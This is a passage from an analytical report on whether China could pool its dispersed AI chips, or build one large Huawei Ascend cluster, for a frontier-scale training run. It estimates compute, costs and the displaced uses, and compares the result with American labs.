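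In another experiment, the researchers started with four learners and added more at times, to imitate chips that are free only at night. Doubling the number of learners for half of the computing work cut training time by 25%, while conventional training gained nothing. A Chinese data centre that is busy by day could therefore contribute at night. Each evening it would have to download the current model and the optimiser's running statistics, which together are about three times the size of the model. For a trillion parameters, with all values stored at 16 bits, the download would take about eight minutes at 100 Gbit/s.

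The main doubt is whether the method works for much larger models. Douillard and colleagues' largest model had about 12.5 billion parameters, and they cite a 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin and colleagues trained over the internet in 2026 with a variant of DiLoCo. The method also seems to improve relative to conventional training as models grow. But nobody has publicly trained a trillion-parameter model this way, and a state project that tried might learn only after months of computing that its model was slightly worse than it should be.

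### What carries over from Europe

Europe's chips are similarly scattered, and *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), written for RAND, examines whether multi-site training could solve the problem. It finds that this would ease two of Europe's three bottlenecks, power and politics, because electricity companies are more willing to supply several medium-sized sites than one enormous one, and more countries could share the benefits of hosting them. Multi-site training would not ease the third, the shortage of chips, but it would let Europe use the chips it has for one large run.

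The finding about chips applies to China with little change. Linking sites could let a frontier run use clusters that are too small on their own, although it wouldn't add any H100e or make an Ascend as fast as a newer Nvidia chip.

Power is a weaker reason for China to spread a run over several sites. Epoch AI notes that some power lines in China, India and the EU can carry over 10 gigawatts, more than the highest-capacity lines in the United States. China's western computing hubs also have cheap electricity. The political benefit would be different too, because Europe needs agreement between governments, whereas Beijing needs provinces and companies to give up chips they already use. Leaving the chips in place might make that easier, since a local government could keep its data centre and a company could take its chips back after the run.

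Andersson Lipcsey and Negele put Europe's working capacity at 123,000 H100e at the start of 2026, far below the roughly 2 million estimated for China. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Andersson Lipcsey and Negele must be counting a narrower set of data centres. They give the United States only 1.4 million H100e, while Epoch AI estimates that Google alone had about 5 million. China still probably has a much larger stock than Europe, so it is more likely to have enough chips for a frontier run without using its smallest sites.

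The first recommendation is to map spare electricity and fibre connections. China has already begun this through its national computing network, although a register of chips is little help in judging whether the lines between them are fast enough for training.

### What Chinese engineers have tested

The most ambitious Chinese claim is about the Future Network Test Facility (also called the China Environment for Network Innovation), a state-backed research network with 55,000 km of fibre linking 40 cities. According to Gizmodo (2025), the network's director, Liu Yunjie, told the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily in December 2025 that it could connect distant computing centres so that they work together at 98% of the efficiency of a single centre.

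The figure may well be true, but it means little without knowing the model's size and the link's speed. A one-billion-parameter model with ten-second steps would reach 98% over a 100 Gbit/s line, even if the chips stopped for every exchange, because each exchange would take only 0.16 seconds. A trillion-parameter model would need 160 seconds per exchange over the same line.

When the network passed its official inspection, the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) described an experiment that moved 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou, over about 1,000 km according to Tom's Hardware. The experiment shows that the network can carry a lot of data, but it did not test a training run, in which many chips have to exchange data repeatedly and a delay to any of them can hold up the rest.

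China Telecom's tests are better evidence because they involved actual training. In one, the company trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips connected by 120 km of fibre and reached over 95% of single-site performance with both data and pipeline parallelism, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom achieves 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*.

Researchers from China Telecom and Huawei reported a loss of only 3% in a test of the same size and distance, in a journal paper published in July 2026 (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*). They reduced the traffic between sites, controlled how fast each server sent data and gave priority to the most urgent packets. They call the test the first production deployment of such training, which is hard to accept because Meta had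 already trained Llama 4 across several buildings on about a hundred times as many chips.

The company later extended the distance to 500 km with a 177-billion-parameter model, again on 1,024 chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. It used what it calls a "wide-area lossless" network. Preventing packet loss is a sensible priority, given how badly it affected Meta's simulations.

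A national pool would need far more than a thousand chips at two sites. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* puts the bandwidth needed between sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips at 100 Tbit/s to more than 1,000 Tbit/s, at least ten times the 10 Tbit/s in the worked example. Software can avoid some of this increase by combining gradients within each site before sending them. But more chips finish each step sooner, which leaves less time for each exchange between sites.

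Chinese network engineers also have doubts. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, complain that the carriers and other groups have announced many multi-site tests but published few details. They mention one test close to what a pool would need, in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom trained a model on different makes of chip over 1,500 km. But they say that engineers set up nearly all the tests by hand, and that none combined data centres with different owners.

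In the white paper, Zhou and colleagues say that only a few developers still pretrain frontier models. They are designing their system mainly for ordinary companies that want to adapt an existing model, a job that might take a few dozen chips for three days. They say developers of the largest models look for identical chips in the same city and use no more than three sites. By contrast, Liu Yunjie, who is affiliated with the same laboratory, recommended large-scale cooperation between computing centres to overcome shortages at single sites in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network*.

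### How the number and size of sites change the cost

That preference makes sense because every site in data parallelism has to exchange updates for the whole model, however few chips the site has. With N sites in a ring, each sends 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N times the model's size, which is equal to the model's size for two sites and almost twice that for a hundred.

The table applies this to a trillion-parameter model trained on 100,000 H100e, with an exchange every 100 steps (20 minutes). It uses Hanso's price for a private line in China, about $22,000 a month per Gbit/s, and assumes that the sites spread their traffic evenly.

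| Sites | H100e per site | Data sent by each site per exchange | Line rental per H100e per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50,000 | 2.0 TB | $6 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 3.6 TB | $53 |
| 25 | 4,000 | 3.8 TB | $141 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 4.0 TB | $581 |

An H100e bought at the $18,000 price in the Supermicro smuggling case costs $300 a month over five years. With two sites, the lines add 2% to that, but with a hundred sites they cost nearly twice as much as the chips. A national project would pay much less than these line prices, because large lines are cheaper per Gbit/s and the state owns the carriers. The hundred small sites would still need about a hundred times as much line capacity per chip as the two large ones. If the sites exchanged data every 24 steps, as Google DeepMind did, traffic would roughly quadruple, although 4-bit compression could offset most of the increase.

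More sites may also make the model worse. When Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners instead of 8, its text results hardly changed, but its average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 33.6%. They expect larger models to be less affected. Using a hundred learners would be a much bigger increase. Each site would also need staff able to keep its chips running and install every software update.

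The project would naturally start with China's 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards. At the average speed of Chinese chips, a 10,000-card cluster has about 3,800 H100e, so 26 clusters of that size would supply 100,000 H100e. The project would need fewer clusters if it could get the larger ones. Smaller centres would add little to the training run relative to the effort of connecting them, but they could still generate synthetic data or rollouts, which doesn't require exchanging gradients.

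## Would one large cluster of Chinese chips be easier than pooling?

The state could leave existing chips with their owners and send new Chinese chips to a single builder, most likely Huawei, which would put them on one campus. That would avoid the mixed hardware and long-distance links of a pool. But the builder would still have to get enough chips and keep a hundred thousand or more of them working on the same model.

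### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would provide about 880,000 H100e of computing power, compared with 23 million H100e from the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia will sell. Corvino's forecast of at most 460,000 H100e was lower because it covered only the Ascend 910C, while Epoch AI also counts the new 950 series.

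Memory limits chip production more than anything else. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to supply it with data fast enough. US rules have kept foreign HBM out of China since the end of 2024, and Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make their own. Epoch AI therefore based its estimate on the memory available from each source. The last column below shows the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed, which is 0.51 of an H100 for the 950s and 0.79 for the 910C.

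| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The memory stockpile dates from late 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) counts 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the US rule's announcement and its enforcement. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the total, or about 166 million gigabytes, and used about 122 million by the end of 2025. The rest is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after allowing for chips spoiled in assembly. Memory smuggled in 2025 reduced the amount drawn from the stockpile, which left enough for another 150,000.

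Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026, with only 14% of that year's compute coming from chips with Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors. Patel and colleagues believed this smuggling route had already closed by September 2025.

Making the arithmetic part of the chip was less of a problem. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could supply more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei had the HBM to go with them. SMIC may have less spare capacity now. Its most advanced stable production process was running at over 93% of capacity in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*.

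Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China's memory makers have 18 times their end-of-2026 HBM capacity, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

These ratios matter a lot for the race with the United States, but a single cluster needs only a fixed number of chips. The 950PR is poorly suited to such a cluster because Huawei designed it for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's prompt. The other 750,000 chips in the table come to about 500,000 H100e. A quarter of them would supply about 125,000 H100e in a year, more than OpenAI used for its largest run of 2024.

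However, the supply of suitable chips could dip in 2027 if Chinese HBM production does not grow fast enough to replace the stockpile. Huawei plans to launch the 960DT, a training chip with about twice the speed, in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The earlier launch does not increase the supply of memory, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted supply could not keep up with demand.

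### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks with optical cables, and any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 chips in one rack, with links about twice as fast.

By the chip ratings in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, the two systems compare as follows at 16 bits:

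384 × 0.78 petaflops ≈ 300 petaflops for Huawei

72 × 2.5 petaflops = 180 petaflops for Nvidia

The Huawei system is 1.7 times as fast but uses about four times the power, so it needs about 2.4 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. It also has 49 terabytes of fast memory, three times the 16 terabytes needed for a trillion-parameter model. This makes tensor parallelism easier, because more of the model fits inside the fast network.

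The successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to connect 8,192 chips. Epoch AI points out that Huawei can't build a network that lets so many chips communicate at full speed simultaneously. The design has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and data travelling between distant chips may hit congestion. Performance will therefore depend on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works.

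Huawei exhibited a single pod of 1,024 chips in Shanghai in July 2026, as Yang (2026) describes in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. The pod runs at one exaflop at 8 bits, equal to about 520 H100e, so a project would need nearly 200 such pods to reach 100,000 H100e.

Huawei's largest design for this generation has not been built. It would join 64 SuperPoDs into a "SuperCluster" with a speed of 524 exaflops at 8 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025). That is about 265,000 H100e and would take 524,288 Ascend 950DTs, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 in 2026. In September Huawei said that its largest systems could support a million chips, but that figure describes how many chips the network can connect, not how many anyone can buy.

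### Horinger

The largest known site with Huawei chips is the company's own campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the campus's size from satellite images, company statements and rooftop cooling equipment.

| Date | Building that starts work | Total H100e | Total power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | 4 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
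| August 2026 | 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (projected) | 2 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (projected) | 6 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, so the first building took 20 months. Capacity then quadrupled in 14 months. Epoch AI puts the cost so far at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. Horinger uses 18% as much power but has only 7% as much computing capacity, so each H100e at Horinger uses roughly two and a half times as much electricity. This agrees well with the comparison of the two companies' systems.

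The August 2026 total almost exactly matches the world record in August 2024, when Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100e. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then. In February 2025, it passed the 141,000 H100e projected for Horinger in 2028.

Horinger's main attraction for a national project is that Huawei already owns all the chips there. The site has more computing power than the few tens of thousands of idle H100e that the state could probably find elsewhere. But it mixes 910Bs with 910Cs, and Epoch AI doesn't report any training run that spans the site's buildings.

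### Sugon's 100,000 accelerators

The other candidate is the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators that the state-backed server maker Sugon completed in July 2026. It had 60,000 in April, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). According to Chen's *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (2026), the processors come from Hygon and other Chinese makers, and the cluster is connected to the national computing network.

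Sugon has not published a speed that allows a direct conversion to H100e. But it showed a smaller system in December 2025 with 10,240 cards and just over 5 exaflops, described by Li (2025) in *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统*. Both systems fit 640 cards in a rack, so they may well use the same card. On that assumption:

5 exaflops ÷ 10,240 ≈ 0.49 petaflops per card

0.49 petaflops × 100,000 = 49 exaflops

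This equals about 49,000 H100e if Sugon rated the smaller system at 16 bits, or 25,000 if it rated it at 8 bits. Zakaria's count put Hygon's total at no more than 45,000 H100e, mostly up to the end of 2025. So either Hygon's production rose sharply in 2026, other makers supplied many of the cards, or the 25,000 figure is closer to correct.

Having a cluster of 100,000 cards does not yet mean that a developer can train one model on all of them. Li Bin, a senior vice-president at Sugon, told China Securities Journal that no large model could run on that many, and that a developer given all of them would struggle to get much more performance. Leading Chinese AI companies had completed pretraining using around 10,000 of the cluster's cards. Li was promoting the cluster, so his admission of this limit is more convincing than the announcement.

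An executive at MetaX, a rival chipmaker, described the same limit in Jiemian's *From chips to systems* (2026). He said China can broadly build clusters of 10,000 cards, but keeping the network stable becomes much harder as clusters grow toward 100,000. Sugon and a Beijing institute for AI in science have still started work on a second system of the same size.

A third site may eventually be larger than both. The AI developer Z.ai has built a 1-gigawatt data centre for Chinese chips and switched on part of it, according to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, a full gigawatt would support about 476,000 H100e. That is more than half of Huawei's output for 2026, so the data centre will probably stay partly empty for a long time.

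### Which models have developers trained on Chinese chips?

Developers have now trained several large models entirely on Chinese chips. China Telecom and Huawei trained one family, with 105 billion to over a trillion parameters, from start to finish on Huawei's Ascend chips. They reported in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) that training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to several thousand.

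Z.ai, which can't legally buy Nvidia chips, trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Ascends. Tom's Hardware reports that the model led the rankings of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) within a week of its release in June 2026. GLM-5.2 is the best evidence that Chinese chips can produce a competitive model, but Z.ai has not said how many chips it used or how long the training took.

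The largest known run belongs to the delivery company Meituan, which trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token, and it learned from 35 trillion tokens. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, works out the computing required:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

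That is about a thirtieth of Dean's estimate for OpenAI's largest run of 2024. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, so they can't be 910Cs and are probably older 910Bs or something similar. At the conversion rate implied by Zakaria's count, 50,000 910Bs equal only about 16,000 H100e.

Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days, allowing for time lost to failures. The estimate assumes that the chips did useful work at 30% of their rated speed, as Huawei reported for a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends. Meituan says training never went so wrong that it had to return to an earlier version of the model. But it has not disclosed how long the run took or how often chips failed, the figures a national project would most need.

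DeepSeek had a worse experience when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascends. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei's own researchers acknowledge the chips' poor reputation. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to change the "common perception" that Ascends are unsuitable for efficiently training models on text and images.

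When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that Ascends did some of the training. Nothing Cunningham examined, including Huawei's statement, shows that they did the pretraining, so reports that V4 was "trained on Huawei" can easily mislead. In a leaked talk to investors, DeepSeek's founder reportedly said the company's allocation was about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham calculates that these could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of the training that follows pretraining, such as producing rollouts.

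Other researchers have done later-stage training of V4 on Ascends. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes adapting the smaller V4-Flash on 128 Ascend 910Cs for 800 steps without interruption. Such training is useful for companies that want to customise the model, but it is far easier than pretraining.

Developers who have a choice still seem to prefer Nvidia. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese engineers said frontier training still relied largely on recent Nvidia chips in other countries. The US rule of November 2026 may force more developers to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and that experience would improve Huawei's software.

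### Speed and reliability

Rated speed overstates how much training a cluster of Ascends can do. Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the arithmetic speed of an Ascend 950DT, but Cunningham estimates that it does eight to ten times as much training. On those figures, 100,000 H100e of Ascends would do about as much training as 50,000 to 60,000 H100e of Nvidia chips. The 910C also cannot natively use the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trains, so for that kind of training it has about 40% of an H100's speed rather than 79%.

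Weaker chips also mean more failures, because the cluster needs more of them. A cluster of 100,000 H100e needs about 198,000 Ascend 950DTs or 40,000 Nvidia B200s. If each chip stopped the run once every 50,000 hours, as in the earlier example, the Ascend cluster would stop about every 15 minutes and the Nvidia cluster every 75 minutes. Software that keeps the rest of the cluster running when a chip fails would be essential.

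A pool of mixed chips would have these problems too, plus the difficulty of tracing faults through several makers' software. Meituan's 50,000 chips also far exceed the few thousand used in any published run on mixed chips, so a uniform cluster is the less risky choice for pretraining.

Building one large cluster would not necessarily be faster than pooling. Existing chips are available as soon as their owners give them up, although the engineering might take a year. New chips arrive gradually, and a project that took a quarter of Huawei's HBM-equipped chips at the 2026 rate would need almost ten months to collect 100,000 H100e. A new building takes about two years, by Epoch AI's average for Horinger, but the state could use some of the half-empty halls that local governments have already built.

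Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pretrain a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, or 33 to 146 days depending on efficiency and failures. That covers only the final run, which may be a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. Cunningham suggests the whole programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year.

### Who would have to agree?

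A pool of 100,000 H100e might need the cooperation of two dozen data centres with different owners. A new cluster needs far fewer companies to agree, and Beijing has more influence over a few suppliers than over every company that has already bought chips. It could tell Huawei which customers to supply first and direct CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, to favour Huawei.

But new chips have prospective buyers too. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to over 370 customers by September 2026, or about three each. Diverting a quarter of production would make many of these customers wait. Alibaba, Baidu and the chipmaker Cambricon also need Chinese HBM for their own chips, so giving Huawei a larger share would slow them down. Companies would probably object less to a delayed order than to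 losing chips they already use, but the state would still be choosing between companies.

A cluster of Chinese chips would also leave the best chips outside the project. Even on the lower estimate given earlier, the Nvidia chips that ByteDance bought in 2025 alone have more computing power than a state cluster of Ascends equivalent to 100,000 H100s would.

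## How large a training run could the pooled chips support, and what would it displace?

If half of the AI chips inside China trained one model for 100 days, they could do roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about twice the largest run with a public estimate, but probably a little less than the biggest American runs of late 2026. The run would use about seven times as much chip time as Chinese developers use for training in a year.

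### The calculation

Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk gives 1.8 million H100e inside China. Suppose Beijing diverts half of that, 900,000 H100e. Each H100e can do 0.989 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and 30% of that speed might go to useful work. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts GPT-4's training time at 90 to 100 days, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. So the pool could do:

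900,000 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Mixed chips and long distances between data centers would slow the run. If they halved its speed, the total would fall to about 1.15 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still more than a hundred times the compute used to train Meituan's LongCat-2.0, the largest known run on Chinese chips.

Halving may not be cautious enough, even though the tests described earlier mostly lost less than half, because this pool would be far larger. At the average speed of chips in China, 900,000 H100e is about 2.4 million physical chips, a thousand times as many as in the largest published run on mixed chips. If each chip stopped the run once every 50,000 hours, the pool would have a failure every 75 seconds. The result therefore assumes that engineers can solve problems nobody has yet faced at this size.

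Training with 8-bit numbers would at most double the speed of the chips that support the usual 8-bit format. Those chips supply only about 45% of the compute in Zakaria's count, so the pool's total compute could rise by no more than 45%.

### Which assumption matters most?

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. The last row changes all five together.

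| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Size of run (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute inside China (H100e) | 1.15 million | 1.8 million | 3.0 million | 0.7–1.9 |
| Share diverted | 10% | 50% | 70% | 0.2–1.6 |
| Utilisation (share of rated speed) | 15% | 30% | 35% | 0.6–1.3 |
| Length of run | 60 days | 100 days | 150 days | 0.7–1.7 |
| Speed left after mixing and distance | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0.6–1.7 |
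| All five | – | – | – | 0.02–7.1 |

The range for the stock runs from the sum of the low ends of Zakaria's ranges for legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips to the sum of the high ends. The range for utilisation comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining by two Chinese companies. A 10% share is somewhat more than the state could get from suitable idle chips, and 70% is the share the development zone in *AI 2027* reaches by the end of 2027 in the story. The other two ranges are guesses.

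The share of chips diverted to the project affects the result most, changing it sevenfold, while no other variable changes it more than threefold. It is also the only variable that depends mainly on a political decision. A longer run is the easiest way to do more computing, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a longer run would leave the model more out of date when it was released.

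The stock has probably grown since Zakaria's count. The official total for September 2026 converts to about 2.6 million H100e if it measures 16-bit performance. Half of that would support a training run of about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A smaller pool of better chips could do most of the same work. The American-designed chips other than the H20 amount to 687,000 H100e. Half of that compute, running for 100 days without the losses from mixing in Chinese chips, would do about 0.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or slightly over 0.8 × 10²⁷ if the distance between the chips reduced their output by 5%. That is almost three quarters of the middle result from 38% of the compute. But the state would have to find these chips first, since most are smuggled.

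### Would the run match the American frontier?

American developers rarely publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. The pooled run would be more than twice as large. But Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest model released in December 2026 would have taken about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

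The size of American data centres suggests a lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that the largest had about 490,000 H100e in February 2026. At 30% utilisation, it could do 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100e from the middle of the year, could do 2.8 × 10²⁷. Companies can combine sites, but they rarely give a whole site to one run. A model released in late 2026 must also have finished most of its training months earlier.

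The frontier in late 2026 is therefore probably between 1.3 and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more likely in the lower half of that range. A training run on half of China's chips would come close but probably not reach it. The run might just reach the frontier if the official figure for the chip stock is correct, or if mixing chips causes smaller losses than assumed.

A pooled run would not stay at the frontier for long. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it will rise by 55% during the 100 days of training, so a run that matched the frontier on the first day would be a third below it by the last. Preparing the pool might take another year. In late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e, which would perform about 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

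China's stock would grow in the meantime. If it grew by another 146%, as official capacity did in the year to September 2026, half of it could do 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than half the projected American run. The American developer might also need only one site. Epoch AI expects Google to have a site with 2 million H100e by October 2027. It expects Meta to have one with 3.7 million by January 2028, twice what Zakaria counted in all of China.

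### What single American companies have

The gap looks wider when the comparison is with everything a company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
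| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figure for OpenAI is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted that to H100e using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, came to 1.64 million H100e.

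OpenAI alone had almost as much compute as Zakaria counted inside China, and a pool of half the country's chips would have had less than Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which suggests that their compute will have roughly quadrupled in a year. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e, nearly eight times the pool. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026.

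### One run is not a research programme

A national project couldn't put its whole pool into one training run, just as OpenAI would not put all 7 million H100e into one. Before a large run, researchers test many training recipes on smaller models and train some models they never release. Generating artificial data and producing rollouts for reinforcement learning also take many chips.

Denain and Wu estimated the final run's share of this work, including reinforcement learning, by comparing companies' spending on research compute with the computing their released models needed. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The two Chinese figures are based on documents the companies published when they listed in Hong Kong.

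These shares are hard to reconcile with Dean's guess that training runs took 40% of OpenAI's compute that year. Dean may have counted runs that never led to a release. Still, Denain and Wu have data from three companies, and all three used most of their research budget for something other than the final run.

The pooled run would take 90 million H100e-days (900,000 H100e for 100 days). If the run made up 9.6% to 22.6% of the project's research compute, the project would need 400 to 940 million H100e-days in total, which would occupy every chip in Zakaria's count for 7 to 17 months.

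A more realistic plan would be to keep the 900,000 H100e for a year and divide them between the final run and everything else. With the same percentages, the final run would get 0.4 to 0.95 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or from slightly less than it took to train Grok 4 to nearly twice as much.

A project that follows others may need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's high percentage fits this, as Anthropic has accused the company of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its percentage is close to OpenAI's. Even if a project needs many experiments, they are easier to divide among data centres than the final run, since many of them fit in a single one.

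Skipping experiments would be risky. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model. It adds that some observers blame weaker algorithms. By contrast, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the total including experiments was probably higher.

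### What the chips would stop doing

In a rough estimate for ChinaTalk, Corvino put all AI training by Chinese developers at about 298 million H100e-hours a year. This covers five large labs, ten medium-sized ones, five state and military organisations, and work on video, images and self-driving cars. The pooled run would take 2.16 billion H100e-hours. Even if every other developer stopped training for a year, the project would have only about a seventh of the chip time it needed. The rest would have to come from chips that are used for inference, idle or not yet installed.

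By Corvino's figures from early 2026, a pool of 900,000 H100e might have left enough chips for inference. Inference needed about 431,000 installed H100e, and another 900,000 would have remained outside the pool. But he also considered twofold, fivefold and tenfold growth in inference during 2026. Twofold growth would take up nearly all of the remaining chips, and fivefold growth would need 2.2 million H100e, more than Zakaria counted in the country.

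Better software and new chips must have absorbed part of the growth, but BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, still described compute in China as scarce in August. Diverting half of it now would almost certainly disrupt services people are using. The disruption would be worse if the new American rule on rented chips also forced Chinese companies to move work back from Malaysia.

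Corvino estimates that 300 million casual chatbot users, who send a few short questions a day, need only about 1,000 H100e in total, so cutting their service would free little computing power. Business customers who build AI models into their own software use the most, at about 50,000. He assigns 30,000 to recommendation systems for video and shopping apps, and 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses, the figure he trusts least. If the state protected its own uses, the cuts would fall mainly on businesses and on the recommendation systems that earn internet companies much of their money.

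American companies with far more chips already ration compute. Tech Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free compute, and that Anthropic began to meter use during busy weekday hours. Both companies decided for themselves which services to cut or limit, but in a national pool, ByteDance or Alibaba would lose customers to help train a model that might belong to someone else.

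The pooled run's chip time would be worth $3.2 to $6.5 billion at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for each Nvidia H800. That is 9 to 18 times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research compute in a year. It is still less than the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The Chinese state could easily pay companies that much in compensation, but they could not use the money to rent replacement chips in China, because the pool would have taken them. The companies would also lose some customers permanently.

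Other labs would also lose time. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, scoring about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If Z.ai could not train for 100 days while its American rivals kept their pace, that lag could grow to nine or ten months. A year-long pool would do much more harm, and the country would depend on the national model being good.

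A smaller pool would avoid most of this. Using a tenth of the chips for 100 days would take computing time worth $0.6 to $1.3 billion, and many of the chips could come from spare capacity. But after the same losses from mixing chips and spreading them across distant sites, they would perform only 0.23 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than half of what it took to train Grok 4 in 2025.

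## What does China's record of technology megaprojects show?

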